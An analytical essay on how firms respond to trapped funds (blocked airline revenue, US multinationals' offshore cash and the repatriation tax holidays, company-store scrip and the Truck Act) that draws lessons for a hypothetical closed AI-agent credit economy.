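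A government can block funds through paperwork, without banning transfers. Algeria's balance of blocked funds rose from $178 million in April 2025 to $307 million six months later, after its trade ministry added an approval step to already long paperwork. Alawadhi says Algeria could clear the debt, but blames the procedure. A sandbox that allowed cash-outs could end up as closed as one that banned them if the operator had to approve each withdrawal by hand and fell behind.

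The recent fall in total blocked funds may not last. In July 2026, African airlines were worried that the sums were growing, according to CAPA's *AFRAA airlines express concern over growing amount of blocked funds in Africa*.

### Taking the money out in another form

A government that stops firms from sending profits abroad usually still lets them pay for imports, because the country's factories need parts and its hospitals need medicine. A company that supplies its own foreign subsidiary can therefore take profits out by raising the prices it charges the subsidiary. Suppose a carmaker's local factory buys $20 million of parts from its parent each year and makes a profit of $10 million, all stuck in local currency. If the parent charges $23 million for the same parts, the factory's profit falls to $7 million and the other $3 million leaves the country as payment for imports.

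Management fees and royalties on a brand or patent can move money in the same way. If the parent funded the factory with a loan instead of buying shares, the factory can also send out interest and repayments. These arrangements cost little because the company already keeps the accounts for both sides of the deal.

Payments between related companies are lawful when they are for something real and at a price that unrelated companies might have agreed. Charging $23 million for parts worth $20 million evades the government's controls. Many cases in between are open to argument, particularly those involving royalties. Nobody else buys the right to use the company's brand in that country, so there is no market price to check.

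Companies can also change when they pay. A subsidiary that fears tighter controls can pay its parent's bills early, and one that sells to the parent can let the parent pay late, which keeps dollars outside the country for longer. This is legal within any deadlines the government sets. Unlike an inflated price, it moves the money only once, because a bill paid early does not have to be paid again later.

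If the subsidiary has nothing to buy from its parent, it can use its local currency to buy something else that foreigners want, such as coffee, and sell it abroad for dollars. This costs more, because a carmaker, for example, knows little about coffee and may have to sell at a loss. Many governments guard against this tactic by requiring exporters to bring their foreign earnings home or hand them over to the central bank. A firm that obeys such a rule ends up with local currency again, and hiding the sale or understating the price to get around the rule is illegal.

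Firms can also move money out through securities, which are easier to send abroad than goods such as coffee. In a trade called *contado con liquidación*, Argentine firms buy a bond or share with pesos in Buenos Aires and sell it for dollars in New York. Suppose the official rate is 100 pesos to the dollar, but the central bank will not sell dollars to a firm that has 100 million pesos. A bond that sells for $100 in New York costs 12,500 pesos in Buenos Aires. The firm can buy 8,000 bonds and sell them for $800,000, which is 20 percent less than the $1 million it would have received at the official rate. Anyone can calculate this exit discount from the official rate and the two bond prices, much as they can use the two prices of a Counter-Strike skin to calculate what a seller gives up for cash.

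The central bank loses no dollars directly in this trade, because the buyer in New York supplies them. Whether the trade is legal depends on the rules at the time. A regulator can make it riskier by requiring firms to hold the bond for some days before selling it abroad, similar to Valve's trade cooldown. A firm may lose money if the bond's price falls during the wait, but it can still get the rest out. The regulator can also refuse official dollars to firms that have used the swap.

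A firm that finds all these routes too costly or risky can buy land or an office building. This is usually legal and protects the money from inflation, but it does not get any of it home. The purchase raises v, the value of the firm's money inside the country, but also ties the firm more closely to a place it may want to leave.

### What American multinationals did

Firms do not disclose inflated invoices, so researchers have to look for signs of them in company accounts. *Capital Controls, Liberalizations, and Foreign Direct Investment* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2006) does this by comparing US multinationals' affiliates (foreign businesses they own or partly own) in countries with and without capital controls, which are rules that limit the movement of money across a border.

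They found that controls reduced the profits affiliates reported by about as much as a 27 percent higher corporate tax rate would. The tax rate is a useful comparison because multinationals already have a reason to report less profit where taxes are high. They interpret the low profits as an attempt to get around the controls. Affiliates in countries with controls were also 9.8 percent more likely to pay dividends to their parents. Many controls still allow some dividends, and a firm that fears stricter rules next year has good reason to pay them now.

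Affiliates in countries with controls also paid interest rates 5.25 percent higher on local loans than affiliates of the same parent in countries without controls. Comparing affiliates of the same parent helps rule out the explanation that weaker companies happened to operate in the controlled countries. Differences between the countries could still explain the gap, since a government that restricts its currency often has other economic troubles that would worry lenders.

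Desai and colleagues conclude that more expensive borrowing and the cost of avoiding capital controls discourage investment. When countries removed their controls, US firms' property, plant and equipment in those countries grew 6.9 percent faster per year. If that means percentage points, these assets would be more than a third larger after five years than if the controls had stayed. Other reforms may explain part of the difference, because governments often lift controls as part of a wider programme.

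Other research supports the main finding but suggests it is less general. Asiedu and Lien, in *Capital Controls and Foreign Direct Investment*, studied 75 developing countries from 1970 to 2000. They looked separately at multiple exchange rates, controls on capital movements, and rules on bringing home or surrendering export earnings. Controls deterred foreign investment overall, but their effect changed over the period, so a figure from one set of countries and years may not apply to another. Later firm-level research has linked controls to higher financing costs and lower investment.

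The multinationals found ways to move money despite the controls, but the controls still discouraged them from investing. A sandbox operator could therefore fail to keep money in and still lose investment that an open boundary would have attracted. It is harder to say whether anyone would invest in a completely sealed agent economy.

### Nigeria's unpaid airlines

An airline has fewer chances than a manufacturer to disguise a payment. Its local office mainly sells tickets, and there may be little that head office could overcharge it for. Airlines have mostly responded to blocked funds by raising fares, complaining and cutting flights.

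In *The Hidden Cost of Blocked Funds*, IATA executive Reynaert (2026) describes what he calls a connectivity risk premium. If a local currency loses 20 percent of its value while an airline waits to convert it, the airline loses 20 percent of its money, and it may also have to borrow to pay its bills in the meantime. An airline that needs $500 from a ticket and expects such a fall would have to charge the equivalent of $625, so passengers pay for the government's delay.

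The backlog of airlines' blocked funds in Nigeria reached $850 million, a peak that Aviation Week's *Blocked funds problem persists as Mozambique becomes the worst offender* dates to 2023–4. Reynaert writes that economy fares rose to thousands of dollars. Some airlines restricted ticket sales or flew less often, and others suspended their flights to the country. Restricting sales is a cautious half-measure, since selling fewer tickets for naira, Nigeria's currency, leaves less money to get stuck.

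The Central Bank of Nigeria then came under new leadership and freed up the currency market, which allowed it to clear much of the backlog, according to Travel Tomorrow. By June 2024, $19 million remained, about 2 percent of the peak.

The airlines might have got their money out of Nigeria even without the suspensions. Nigeria changed its currency policy for the whole economy, which made dollars easier to buy, and it had many reasons to do so besides airlines. The suspensions must have been embarrassing, and high fares hurt travellers who could complain to their own government. That pressure may have helped the airlines' claims get priority.

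Press Portal's *IATA Warns Against Revenue Blockades* (2025) describes how the Airlines Association of Southern Africa bargained over blocked funds in June 2025, when Mozambique was the largest holder of them. The association proposed an agreed programme to release the old money and asked that airlines be allowed to send home the proceeds of current sales immediately. It also wanted airlines to be allowed to sell tickets in foreign currency, including enough to match what the country owed them.

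The plan deals with new revenue separately from the debt. An airline that can sell new tickets in dollars can keep flying while it argues over the money it has already earned, which makes the argument much less urgent for both sides. Mozambique's balance of blocked funds fell from $205 million in April 2025 to $91 million in October, though it isn't clear from these totals whether the government accepted any of the proposals. Deployers could well ask an operator to pay dollars for future jobs while their existing credits stay inside the closed economy.

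Airlines have a stronger case than deployers would, because governments promise in their air service agreements that foreign airlines can send their revenue home. IATA can therefore accuse a government that blocks funds of breaking its word, while a deployer that had accepted closed credit could only argue that a different rule would be better. Even with that stronger case, IATA (2026) complained in April that Algeria's trade ministry and central bank had shown little interest in talking. The airline funds blocked in Algeria fell from $258 million at the end of March to $160 million by June, so officials may have been more responsive than they seemed.

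### When is it worth staying?

IATA warns that airlines may leave a country if they cannot get their money out, though it represents airlines and so has reason to stress the threat. Some airlines did suspend flights to Nigeria, but others kept flying there on reduced schedules. A firm can have good reasons to keep operating where some of its money is stuck.

Suppose an airline earns the equivalent of $100 million a year in a country. It spends $30 million there on airport charges and staff, all in local currency, and the flights also cost $50 million in dollars. If the government converts $55 million, the airline covers its dollar costs and has $5 million left. The remaining $15 million is stuck, but even if that money were worthless, the airline would be better off flying than stopping.

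If the government converts only $40 million, the airline loses $10 million in dollars each year while $30 million piles up. It should stay only if it expects that $30 million to be worth at least $10 million eventually, or if it would lose something else by leaving. Rivals might take over its passengers and landing rights, and it would have to win them back if the currency recovered. A manufacturer has even more to lose by leaving, because it cannot move its factory to another country the way an airline can move its planes.

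Whether a firm leaves thus depends mainly on how much of each year's revenue it can take out. The money already stuck gives it a reason to bargain, but leaving would not release that money and might make the government less willing to pay. The data-cleaning firm's choice would likewise depend on whether its new earnings could cover its model bill.

### Would deployers respond in the same order?

These cases suggest that firms first take money out in disguised or indirect ways, then bargain openly, and leave only when those efforts fail. But this order combines evidence from different firms. Desai and colleagues found the disguised payments among multinationals, while the examples of open bargaining and suspended flights come from airlines. Firms can also do several of these at once, as when an airline lobbies for its money while cutting its schedule.

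Firms probably respond in this order because repricing an invoice between two parts of the same company takes an afternoon, while abandoning a market may throw away years of work. The fixed cost of an internal invoice, F in the earlier formula, is small, and the company can reuse the method every month. Some firms might still go straight to lobbying because of the chance of a penalty, q.

A completely sealed sandbox would block the cheapest corporate methods. The carmaker could use inflated prices because the government still sold dollars for imports. If a sandbox's operator never exchanged credits for anything outside, a deployer could not get dollars by inflating a bill. The deployer would have to find a private buyer for its credits or for goods bought with them, which is closer to Argentina's securities swap.

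But a sandbox with a supervised exchange would be open to the carmaker's trick. Suppose the operator lets firms convert credits only to pay for computing. The data-cleaning firm could set up a sister company that buys $3,000 of model calls a month and bills the firm $4,000 for them. The operator would approve the conversion, and an extra $1,000 would leave each month. The operator could catch this by checking the model provider's published prices. A $1,000 fee for tuning the agent would be harder to catch because, like the carmaker's royalty, it might be for something real and has no standard price.

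Deployers might also find it easier to leave than manufacturers do. They are more like airlines, which can move aircraft to other routes, and software should be even easier to move. A deployer that has few internal invoices to adjust and could run its agent elsewhere within a week might skip most of the sequence. However, a local currency can usually buy land, labour and most of what a country produces, while credits may buy only other agents' services. A deployer would probably have fewer good uses for its trapped balance than an airline would, and so more reason to ask for its money before leaving.

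Finally, some governments delay payment because they are short of dollars, and Reynaert acknowledges that they may have to choose between paying airlines and importing fuel or medicine. A sandbox operator with plenty of dollars might still refuse to pay for safety reasons, and deployers would then have to persuade it. If the operator had no dollars, persuading it would achieve little until it found someone to supply them.

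## How did firms with cash held offshore win a cheaper way to bring it home?

Unlike airlines with blocked funds, US multinationals could always bring their foreign profits home by paying tax on them. They wanted to pay less, and in 2004 Congress gave them a one-year discount. They then began building up profits offshore in the hope of another discount, which makes them useful evidence of what firms do after a temporary chance to move money out has ended.

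### A tax on bringing money home

Until the end of 2017, the United States taxed its companies' foreign profits at 35 percent, less any income tax they had paid abroad. On most business profits, the tax was due only when a foreign subsidiary paid the money to its US parent. *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, 2011) gives the example of a company that earns $100 abroad and pays $20 in tax there. It owes another $15 when it brings the remaining $80 home, which is an exit discount of about 19 percent. If the foreign country had no income tax, the discount would be 35 percent.

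The cash was offshore mainly in an accounting sense. *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits*, by Federal Reserve economists Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova (2019), reports that US multinationals had about $1 trillion in cash abroad at the end of 2017, mostly in US fixed-income securities such as bonds. Bringing the cash home moved it from a foreign subsidiary's books to the US parent's. But the company could not spend it on a US factory or give it to shareholders until it paid the tax, because the law treated either use as bringing the cash home.

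These companies could wait to bring their cash home. A bond pays the same interest whether the parent or a subsidiary owns it, so a dollar held abroad kept most of its value, which may not be true of a credit in a closed agent economy. Companies that needed dollars at home could also borrow them. De Simone, Piotroski and Tomy (2017) note in *Repatriation Taxes and Foreign Cash Holdings* that cash-rich companies such as Apple borrowed to pay for domestic operations and even payments to shareholders.

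A deployer might likewise borrow dollars from a bank if both the deployer and the bank expected the deployer's credits to become convertible. The bank would then lose money if the sandbox failed, even though no credits had left the sandbox.

### The 2004 holiday

The companies got their discount partly through a trade dispute. The World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began charging a 5 percent tariff on the goods concerned, set to rise by a percentage point a month. Repealing the subsidy would save the US Treasury about $50 billion. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) argues that these savings made corporate tax cuts politically possible at a time of large deficits, and that lobbyists competed over how to use them.

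More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and the drug company Eli Lilly, formed a coalition to ask for a "holiday" from the tax on bringing foreign profits home, known as repatriation. Exporters with little money abroad wanted a tax break for domestic manufacturing instead. Congress gave both groups something in the American Jobs Creation Act.

But the campaign began before the tariffs. Dharmapala and colleagues cite a September 2003 J.P. Morgan report on the proposed holiday that included a survey of how companies planned to use the money. The dispute therefore explains the timing of the holiday better than the demand for it, because the companies already had a proposal when $50 billion became available.

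Supporters promised that the money would create jobs. Members of Congress spoke of more than 500,000 jobs over two years, and the Manzella Report cited an economist's estimate of up to 666,000. In the survey and in public statements, companies said they would mainly pay down debt, build, do research and buy other businesses.

The tax holiday let a company deduct 85 percent of the money it brought home, which cut the maximum tax rate from 35 to 5.25 percent. In the earlier example, the extra tax on $100 of profit fell from $15 to $2.25. Companies held an estimated $750 billion abroad, and 843 of them brought home $312 billion. The top 15 accounted for 52 percent of the money brought home. The drug company Pfizer brought home $37 billion, according to the University of Kansas announcement *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

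Most of the money came late. The Federal Reserve's *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* (2019) shows repatriations of about $126 billion in the last quarter of 2005, almost six times as much as a year earlier. They fell to $26 billion in the next quarter.

### Did a dollar of lobbying earn $220?

Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) calculated in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* that companies lobbying for the tax holiday saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

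Researchers can rarely put a value on what lobbyists win, because tax returns are confidential and most laws affect companies for many years. But this tax break covered a single year, and listed companies usually reported what they had brought home in their audited accounts. According to the study's introduction, reprinted by the blogger mjperry (2009) in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*, Alexander and colleagues found 496 companies that had used the tax break, of which 476 gave enough detail to analyse. They collected lobbying records by hand from a Senate database, the Federal Election Commission and annual reports.

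Researchers identified 93 companies that had lobbied for the lower rate. Together, these companies spent $282.7 million on lobbying, brought home $208 billion and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $221 for every dollar spent on lobbying. Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

These figures are strong evidence that the companies that lobbied did well, but they do not show how much of the gain came from lobbying. The other 383 companies brought home about $90 billion at the same low rate, and the study did not identify them as having lobbied for it. Congress might also have passed some version of the holiday without so much lobbying. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if the 93 companies raised its chance of passing from 50 to 60 percent, their lobbying would have earned them a tenth of $62.5 billion on average. That would still be an excellent return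 of about $22 for each dollar they spent.

The $62.5 billion in savings is about 30 percent of the $208 billion, nearly the whole difference between the old tax rate and the new one. It therefore seems to include tax that many companies would never have paid, because they would have left the money abroad or used foreign tax credits to reduce the bill.

Judging by one successful campaign also makes lobbying look more profitable than it usually is, because failed campaigns cost money too. Mazza said nobody knew whether the return was typical, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

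Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of lobbying on how much cash a company brought home. A company with more cash abroad has more reason to lobby and will save more tax, so lobbying and tax savings can rise together even if the lobbying achieves nothing. They therefore looked for something that would affect a company's lobbying spending without directly affecting how much it brought home, and chose the politics of the member of Congress to whom the company had historically given the most. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally would need to spend less on lobbying, because conservatives already favour tax cuts.

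With this method, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million of tax savings for the median company, about a seventh of the Kansas ratio. Chen and colleagues designed the estimate as an upper bound, but it is still hard to interpret because the holiday was open to every multinational. Lobbying could increase one company's savings without increasing anyone else's only by shaping the details of the law in that company's favour.

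The companies spent $282.7 million, less than half a percent of the $62.5 billion they stood to gain. This comparison is the useful part of the evidence for a deployer, because the campaign would have been worth paying for even if it had only a small effect on the vote.

### Where the money went

Congress attached conditions to the tax holiday. Companies had to spend the money on approved purposes, such as hiring US workers, funding research or building in the United States. They could not spend it on dividends, share buybacks or executive pay.

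Dharmapala and colleagues studied the holiday using confidential government surveys of multinationals. They compared companies that already had the most to gain in 2004, because they paid low taxes abroad and had a holding company or a subsidiary in a tax haven, with the rest. Comparing companies that used the holiday with those that did not could mislead, because a company planning a new factory might bring money home to pay for it. On average, the companies with the most to gain increased their repatriations from $23.4 million in 2004 to $122 million in 2005, while the rest went from $17.2 million to $31.9 million.

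For each extra dollar they brought home, companies paid shareholders 60 to 92 cents more, mainly by buying back shares. These estimates are imprecise, but a rough check gives a figure within that range. Companies in the sample that used the holiday brought home $207 billion more than in 2004 and paid shareholders $139 billion more, or 67 cents per extra dollar. The study found no increase in US investment, employment or research that it could attribute to the money.

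Companies could free up cash for share buybacks without breaking the rules. Suppose a company already planned to spend $100 million of its domestic cash on a US laboratory. It could bring home $100 million, assign that money to the laboratory, and use the domestic cash to buy back shares.

However, Faulkender and Petersen found that companies short of capital did invest more, although most of the companies that used the tax holiday were not short of it. Dharmapala and colleagues questioned the data behind that result and found no increase in investment even among companies that had lobbied for the holiday. They also described a survey in which only 6 percent of the companies that used the holiday said they had given up investments because their earnings were stuck abroad.

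Some of the money may have made a round trip. Between the law's passage and the deadline, a parent company could send new capital to a foreign subsidiary, which could then send old profits back at the low tax rate. Companies that brought home $259 billion in 2005 put $104 billion into their foreign subsidiaries over 2004 and 2005. Some of that was ordinary investment, but companies that sent capital abroad brought more home in 2005, whereas in earlier years they had tended to bring less.

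A sandbox operator that approved withdrawals only for good causes would have the same difficulty. Suppose it lets the data-cleaning firm convert 3,000 credits a month to pay its model provider. The firm pays the bill with the converted money, and its owner keeps the $3,000 that would otherwise have come from the firm's bank account. The operator has nothing to detect, unlike with the inflated computing bill from a sister company. The condition still limits how much the firm can withdraw, but it has little effect on how the firm uses the extra money.

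### Waiting for another holiday

Congress presented the holiday as a one-time opportunity, but companies had good reason to hope for another. Suppose a company had $100 in untaxed cash abroad. It would keep $65 if it brought the money home at the full rate and $94.75 during a holiday. If it expected a one-in-five chance of a new holiday within a year, waiting would leave it with $70.95 on average, about 9 percent more than bringing the money home at once. It would therefore wait unless it had an unusually good use for the money at home.

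Such hopes became realistic during the financial crisis. In November 2008, two members of the House tax-writing committee introduced a bill with another temporary rate cut. In March 2011, more bills followed, and supporters of a new holiday started a lobbying group called the WIN America Campaign.

De Simone and colleagues tested whether companies had started saving up cash offshore. They built a statistical profile of a likely user from the companies that took part in the 2004 tax holiday, then applied it to 1,781 multinationals in 2008. The third that fitted the profile best had an average 54 percent chance of using another holiday, compared with less than 6 percent for the third that fitted worst.

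After 2008, the likely users built up extra cash worth 4.0 to 4.9 percent of their assets, while the unlikely users did not. De Simone and colleagues estimate that this extra cash came to between $376 billion and $488 billion across 594 companies. From 2009 to 2011, these companies also bought back about $415 billion less of their own shares than they otherwise would have. They shifted more profits into low-tax countries too, which would increase the amount they could bring home cheaply.

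The rules of the 2004 holiday may have encouraged another kind of preparation. A company with large foreign profits could use the low rate only on about as much money as it had told investors it meant to keep abroad indefinitely, so declaring more could raise its limit. De Simone and colleagues found that likely users of a holiday increased these declarations faster than other companies.

The financial crisis makes the study harder to interpret, since companies hoard cash in a crisis for many reasons. But the pattern held among companies less exposed to the crisis, and similar companies with no foreign business did not show it. There was also no comparable build-up before 2004, when few companies could have foreseen a tax holiday, which suggests that companies learned from the first holiday to wait for another. The main figures cover cash held anywhere, because most companies did not yet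 report their foreign cash separately.

*Repatriation Taxes* (Curtis, Garín and Mehkari, 2019) models a multinational that expects a tax cut and prepares for it. The paper finds that forecasts ignoring these preparations overstate how much money the cut will bring home and understate how much tax revenue it will lose. Some of the money that arrives during a tax holiday would have come home earlier, at the full rate, if the company had not been waiting.

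### The campaign that failed

In October 2011, a Senate subcommittee reported that the 2004 holiday had failed to meet most of its stated aims, and groups such as Citizens for Tax Justice soon added their own criticism. The WIN America Campaign, which was lobbying for a new holiday, disbanded within six months. De Simone and colleagues think the reports slowed the campaign, but they also note that politicians turned from a temporary holiday to permanent reform as the economy improved. Companies could therefore still hope for a lower rate, and a series of proposals from both parties encouraged that hope.

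It is harder to tell whether companies lobbied more as their offshore cash grew. De Simone and colleagues found 34 companies in their sample that lobbied on the repatriation bills between 2011 and 2014. All 34 were among the likely users, which fits the idea that companies with more to gain are more willing to lobby, but they made up less than 6 percent of that group. The rest built up cash offshore and let others do the lobbying, as one would expect from Hirschman's account of voice.

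The Kansas study had found 93 companies lobbying for the first holiday. The two studies chose their companies differently, so the drop to 34 does not prove that lobbying fell, but it does not support the idea that lobbying rose as offshore cash grew. The 34 companies also built up cash no faster than other likely users of a holiday. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that companies had increased their political spending to win another holiday, but they relied on press reports. A better test would compare spending on this one issue with the offshore total each year.

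The offshore total did grow, although estimates of it measure different things. Shapiro and Mathur (2015) estimated that US companies had more than $2 trillion in foreign earnings that they had not brought home. Companies had invested some of those earnings in factories and other businesses, as the Tax Foundation points out, so the amount of cash was smaller. Federal Reserve economists counted only cash and other liquid assets, and estimated about $1 trillion at the end of 2017.

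### The 2017 law

In December 2017, Congress passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which ended US tax on most foreign profits when companies brought them home and imposed a one-time tax on profits they had already built up abroad. The rate was 15.5 percent on cash and other liquid assets and 8 percent on the rest, and companies could pay over eight years. They owed this tax whether or not they brought the money home, so keeping it abroad no longer saved them tax.

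The money then came back quickly. The table compares 2018 with earlier years, using figures from several editions of the official data.

| Period | Brought home | Maximum US tax on bringing it home | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004, average per year | $62 billion | 35% | Dharmapala and colleagues |
| 2005 | $299 billion | 5.25% during the holiday | Dharmapala and colleagues |
| 2006 | $102 billion | 35% for most companies | Dharmapala and colleagues |
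| 2017 | $155 billion | 35% | Los Angeles Times |
| 2018 | $777 billion | None, after the one-time tax | Smolyansky and colleagues |

Companies brought home $777 billion, about 78 percent of the cash that Smolyansky and colleagues estimate they held abroad. Nearly two thirds of it arrived in the first half of the year. President Trump had predicted that trillions would return (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

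Shareholders again seem to have received much of the money. The 15 companies with the most cash abroad increased their share buybacks from $86 billion in 2017 to $231 billion in 2018. Their investment rose too, from 2.3 to 2.8 percent of assets, but it had already been rising for several years.

The law ended the reward for further waiting. Companies that had waited for another 5.25 percent rate did not get it, but they still did better than those that had already paid the full rate. A company that brought home $100 of untaxed profit in 2010 kept $65. One that left the same amount abroad until 2018 kept $84.50, or 30 percent more, and had years to pay the tax. To catch up, the first company would have had to earn about 3.3 percentage points a year more on its money than the second.

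### A one-off opening in a sandbox

The US experience suggests that if a sandbox operator gave in to pressure and allowed a single cheap withdrawal period, deployers would start saving money inside the sandbox for the next one. The operator might see a single period as a safe compromise, since deployers could take out some money before the restrictions returned. But deployers would have reason to doubt a promise that there would be no repeat, because the operator had already given in once.

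Saving up would make withdrawals much less even. Suppose 1,000 firms each withdraw 5,000 credits a month at a steady fee, for a total of 5 million. If the operator instead offers one low-fee week a year and the firms save for it, they withdraw 60 million credits in that week. This is a problem if the operator relies on people to check what crosses the boundary, because they would have a year's withdrawals to check in a week. The operator would also need $60 million at once if it redeemed the credits itself at face value. Congress did not have this problem because the companies already held the dollars.

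Firms in a sandbox with no other way to withdraw money could postpone spending instead of withdrawals. The data-cleaning firm values the services a credit buys at 70 cents. If it thinks it may soon be able to sell credits for 95 cents each, it will put off any purchase that can wait. The agents that would have sold those services lose business, much as shareholders went without buybacks while multinationals built up cash.

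The operator could avoid some of this by taking the 2017 approach: charge a one-time fee on every balance, withdrawn or not, and then allow withdrawals freely. Deployers would have no reason to wait for a better rate, but the economy would no longer be closed. An operator that wanted to keep some control could offer a small monthly allowance at a fixed fee. Deployers would then have no special date to save up for, as long as they believed the fee would never fall.

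## When does the law force closed money to be redeemable?

In 2004 and 2017, Congress made it cheaper for companies to bring home money they already owned. Lawmakers have sometimes gone further and made issuers pay cash for credit intended for use only in their own shops. If a law like that covered agent credits, a deployer could cash out a trapped balance without finding a private buyer or relying on the operator's goodwill.

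### Wages that workers could spend only at the company store

In early nineteenth-century Britain, many employers paid part of their workers' wages in goods, or in notes that workers could exchange for goods at a shop the employer controlled. People called this the truck system. Later, American coal companies did much the same with paper coupons and metal tokens called scrip.

According to The West Virginia Encyclopedia, scrip kept cash in the company's business, left less payroll money for thieves to steal, and guaranteed that the company store got paid. Scrip was also cheap to make. FEE's *Free Market Money in Coal-Mining Communities* (1989), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, calculates that a company could buy 5,000 tokens for about $150 and a machine to dispense them for perhaps $100. At an average face value of 25 cents, the tokens replaced $1,250 in cash.

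Workers needed ordinary money for rent and other bills, so they often sold what they received at a loss. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Edward Littleton told the House of Commons in March 1830 about a workman who was owed 30 shillings and was given a suit instead. The employer had bought the suit for 15 shillings from the tailor who made it, and the workman sold it back to the same tailor for 12. The employer therefore settled the debt for half its value, and the workman's exit discount was 60 percent.

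Scrip could sell at a steep discount even if the company store was a decent place to shop. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, found that prices at American company stores were generally similar to those at independent stores nearby. FEE puts them 4 to 7 percent higher, so at those prices a dollar of scrip bought what 93 to 96 cents would buy elsewhere. A miner who sold scrip for 75 cents on the dollar probably wanted something the store did not sell. The inside value of scrip, v, was high for the scrip a miner needed for the week's groceries and much lower for any left over.

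### Who pressed for the Truck Act

Littleton wanted to ban the payment of wages in goods. He said Parliament had received more than 60 petitions against the practice, and that those he had presented the night before had at least 20,000 signatures. The petitioners included workmen, magistrates and, according to Hansard, shopkeepers in the Staffordshire Potteries who were losing trade to the employers' shops.

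Employers who paid in money also petitioned for a ban. Littleton argued that an employer who made a 15 percent profit on the goods he gave his workers could undercut a rival who paid in money. The rival would then have to copy him or go bankrupt.

Opponents thought Parliament should leave wage bargains alone. The MP Joseph Hume dismissed the campaign as "senseless clamour", according to Hansard. Lord Wharncliffe, who took the bill through the House of Lords, answered the general objection by saying that these workers were not free agents, because an employer could entangle them until they had to deal with him. Littleton had described employers doing this by letting workers run up debts.

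Tan (2011), in *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent‐seeking state in Britain*, argues that the government acted partly to protect its own profit from issuing money, which private notes reduced.

The Truck Act of October 1831 required employers in certain trades to pay wages in coin. According to Hansard, the Bishop of Gloucester warned during the debate that employers would get around it by hiring only people who shopped at their stores. The practice did survive, and Tan estimates that as late as the third quarter of the century, scrip from coal firms was worth at least 9 to 24 percent as much as all the banknotes issued by English country banks or by Scottish banks.

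### Knoxville Iron Company v. Harbison

Tennessee took a different approach in 1899. It let employers go on issuing scrip but gave whoever held it a right to cash.

The Knoxville Iron Company had about 200 workers. It paid them in cash once a month and always kept back about 20 days' wages. Every Saturday afternoon, workers who did not want to wait for cash could take the wages they had earned as orders for coal. The company paid about three quarters of its wages this way. Some workers used the coal, while others sold their orders at 75 cents on the dollar for money to live on.

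The new law required employers to redeem such orders at face value on a regular payday or once 30 days had passed since issue. Anyone who had bought an order in good faith had the same right as the worker. Samuel Harbison, a licensed securities dealer, bought 614 orders through agents at 85 cents on the dollar and asked the company for cash. The orders had a face value of $1,678, so he had paid about $1,426 and stood to gain about $252, less his agents' and lawyers' costs.

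The company refused to pay and argued that the law violated its freedom of contract. In 1901 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it, by seven votes to two according to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Knoxville Iron Company v. Harbison*. The Court held that a state could require employers to redeem wage orders in cash without violating the Constitution's protection of contracts. It quoted the Tennessee court's view that the law put workers and employers on a more equal footing. The company had to pay only the wages it had agreed to.

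Workers gained from the law without going to court, because Harbison paid them 10 cents more on the dollar than earlier buyers had. Orders still sold at a discount, since a buyer might have to wait 30 days and then sue. The right to sell an order together with the claim to cash was probably essential, because few workers would have sued over a few dollars, but a dealer with 614 orders could spread the cost of a lawsuit across all of them.

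The table shows what workers gave up to get cash in several places. The British cases are probably among the worst, because Littleton chose them to win a vote. The range for Fentress County comes from the National Park Service's *Scrip*.

| Place | What workers sold | Exit discount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1830 | A suit | 60% | Hansard |
| Staffordshire, 1830 | Beef | 66% | Hansard |
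| Knoxville, before the 1899 law | Coal orders | 25% | U.S. Supreme Court |
| Knoxville, after the 1899 law | Coal orders | 15% | U.S. Supreme Court |
| Fentress County, Tennessee | Scrip | 25–50% | National Park Service |
| West Virginia | Scrip, to traders | 25% or more | The West Virginia Encyclopedia |

Organised labour had campaigned against scrip in Tennessee before the 1899 law. According to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Knights of Labor*, a leader of the union demanded that Governor John Buchanan protect miners from scrip. In West Virginia, labour organisations and independent merchants lobbied for a law that passed in 1891, but its penalties were negligible and nobody enforced it.

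In 1925, coal company lobbyists wrote a West Virginia law that made scrip non-transferable, so independent stores took less of it. Kentucky passed a similar law in 1932, but the National Park Service says that law did little to curb discounting. A sandbox operator could enforce such a rule much more easily, because each account would be linked to a legal owner. If only the firm that earned a credit could redeem it, no dealer could collect small claims and sue over them.

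### Small balances on gift cards

Modern consumer law gives people a much narrower right. Under section 1749.5 of the California Civil Code, the holder of a gift card worth less than $15 can demand cash for it. If the card is worth more, the seller can offer a replacement card instead. The holder of a $40 card could therefore spend $26 and take the remaining $14 in cash.

California's cash-out limit for gift cards was $10 from 2008 until April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Raises Gift Card Cash-Out Threshold to $15* (2026). It also reports an estimate of up to $27 billion in unused balances nationwide. An earlier version of the bill that raised the limit would have set it at $25. Consumer groups supported the bill, and its opponents included retailers, restaurants and the state Chamber of Commerce, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments in September 2025 reduced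 the proposed limit to $15, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

The California Legislature's *SB22* helps with small leftover sums that are hard to spend, but would do almost nothing for a firm with 10,000 credits. It probably would not apply to agent credits anyway, because it generally excludes cards that people can use with multiple sellers. It can also exempt cards that a company gives away in a loyalty programme, so someone who paid for a card has a stronger claim than someone who got it free.

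In March 2025, European consumer authorities published principles for game currencies. Under these, companies should show prices in real money, avoid making players buy more currency than they need, and respect the 14 days in which EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase. A player might therefore get a refund for currency bought last week and not yet spent, but the principles create no general right to cash out currency earned in a game. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may deal with game currencies. In its work programme, it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, so the act does not bind anyone yet.

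### Electronic money and stablecoins

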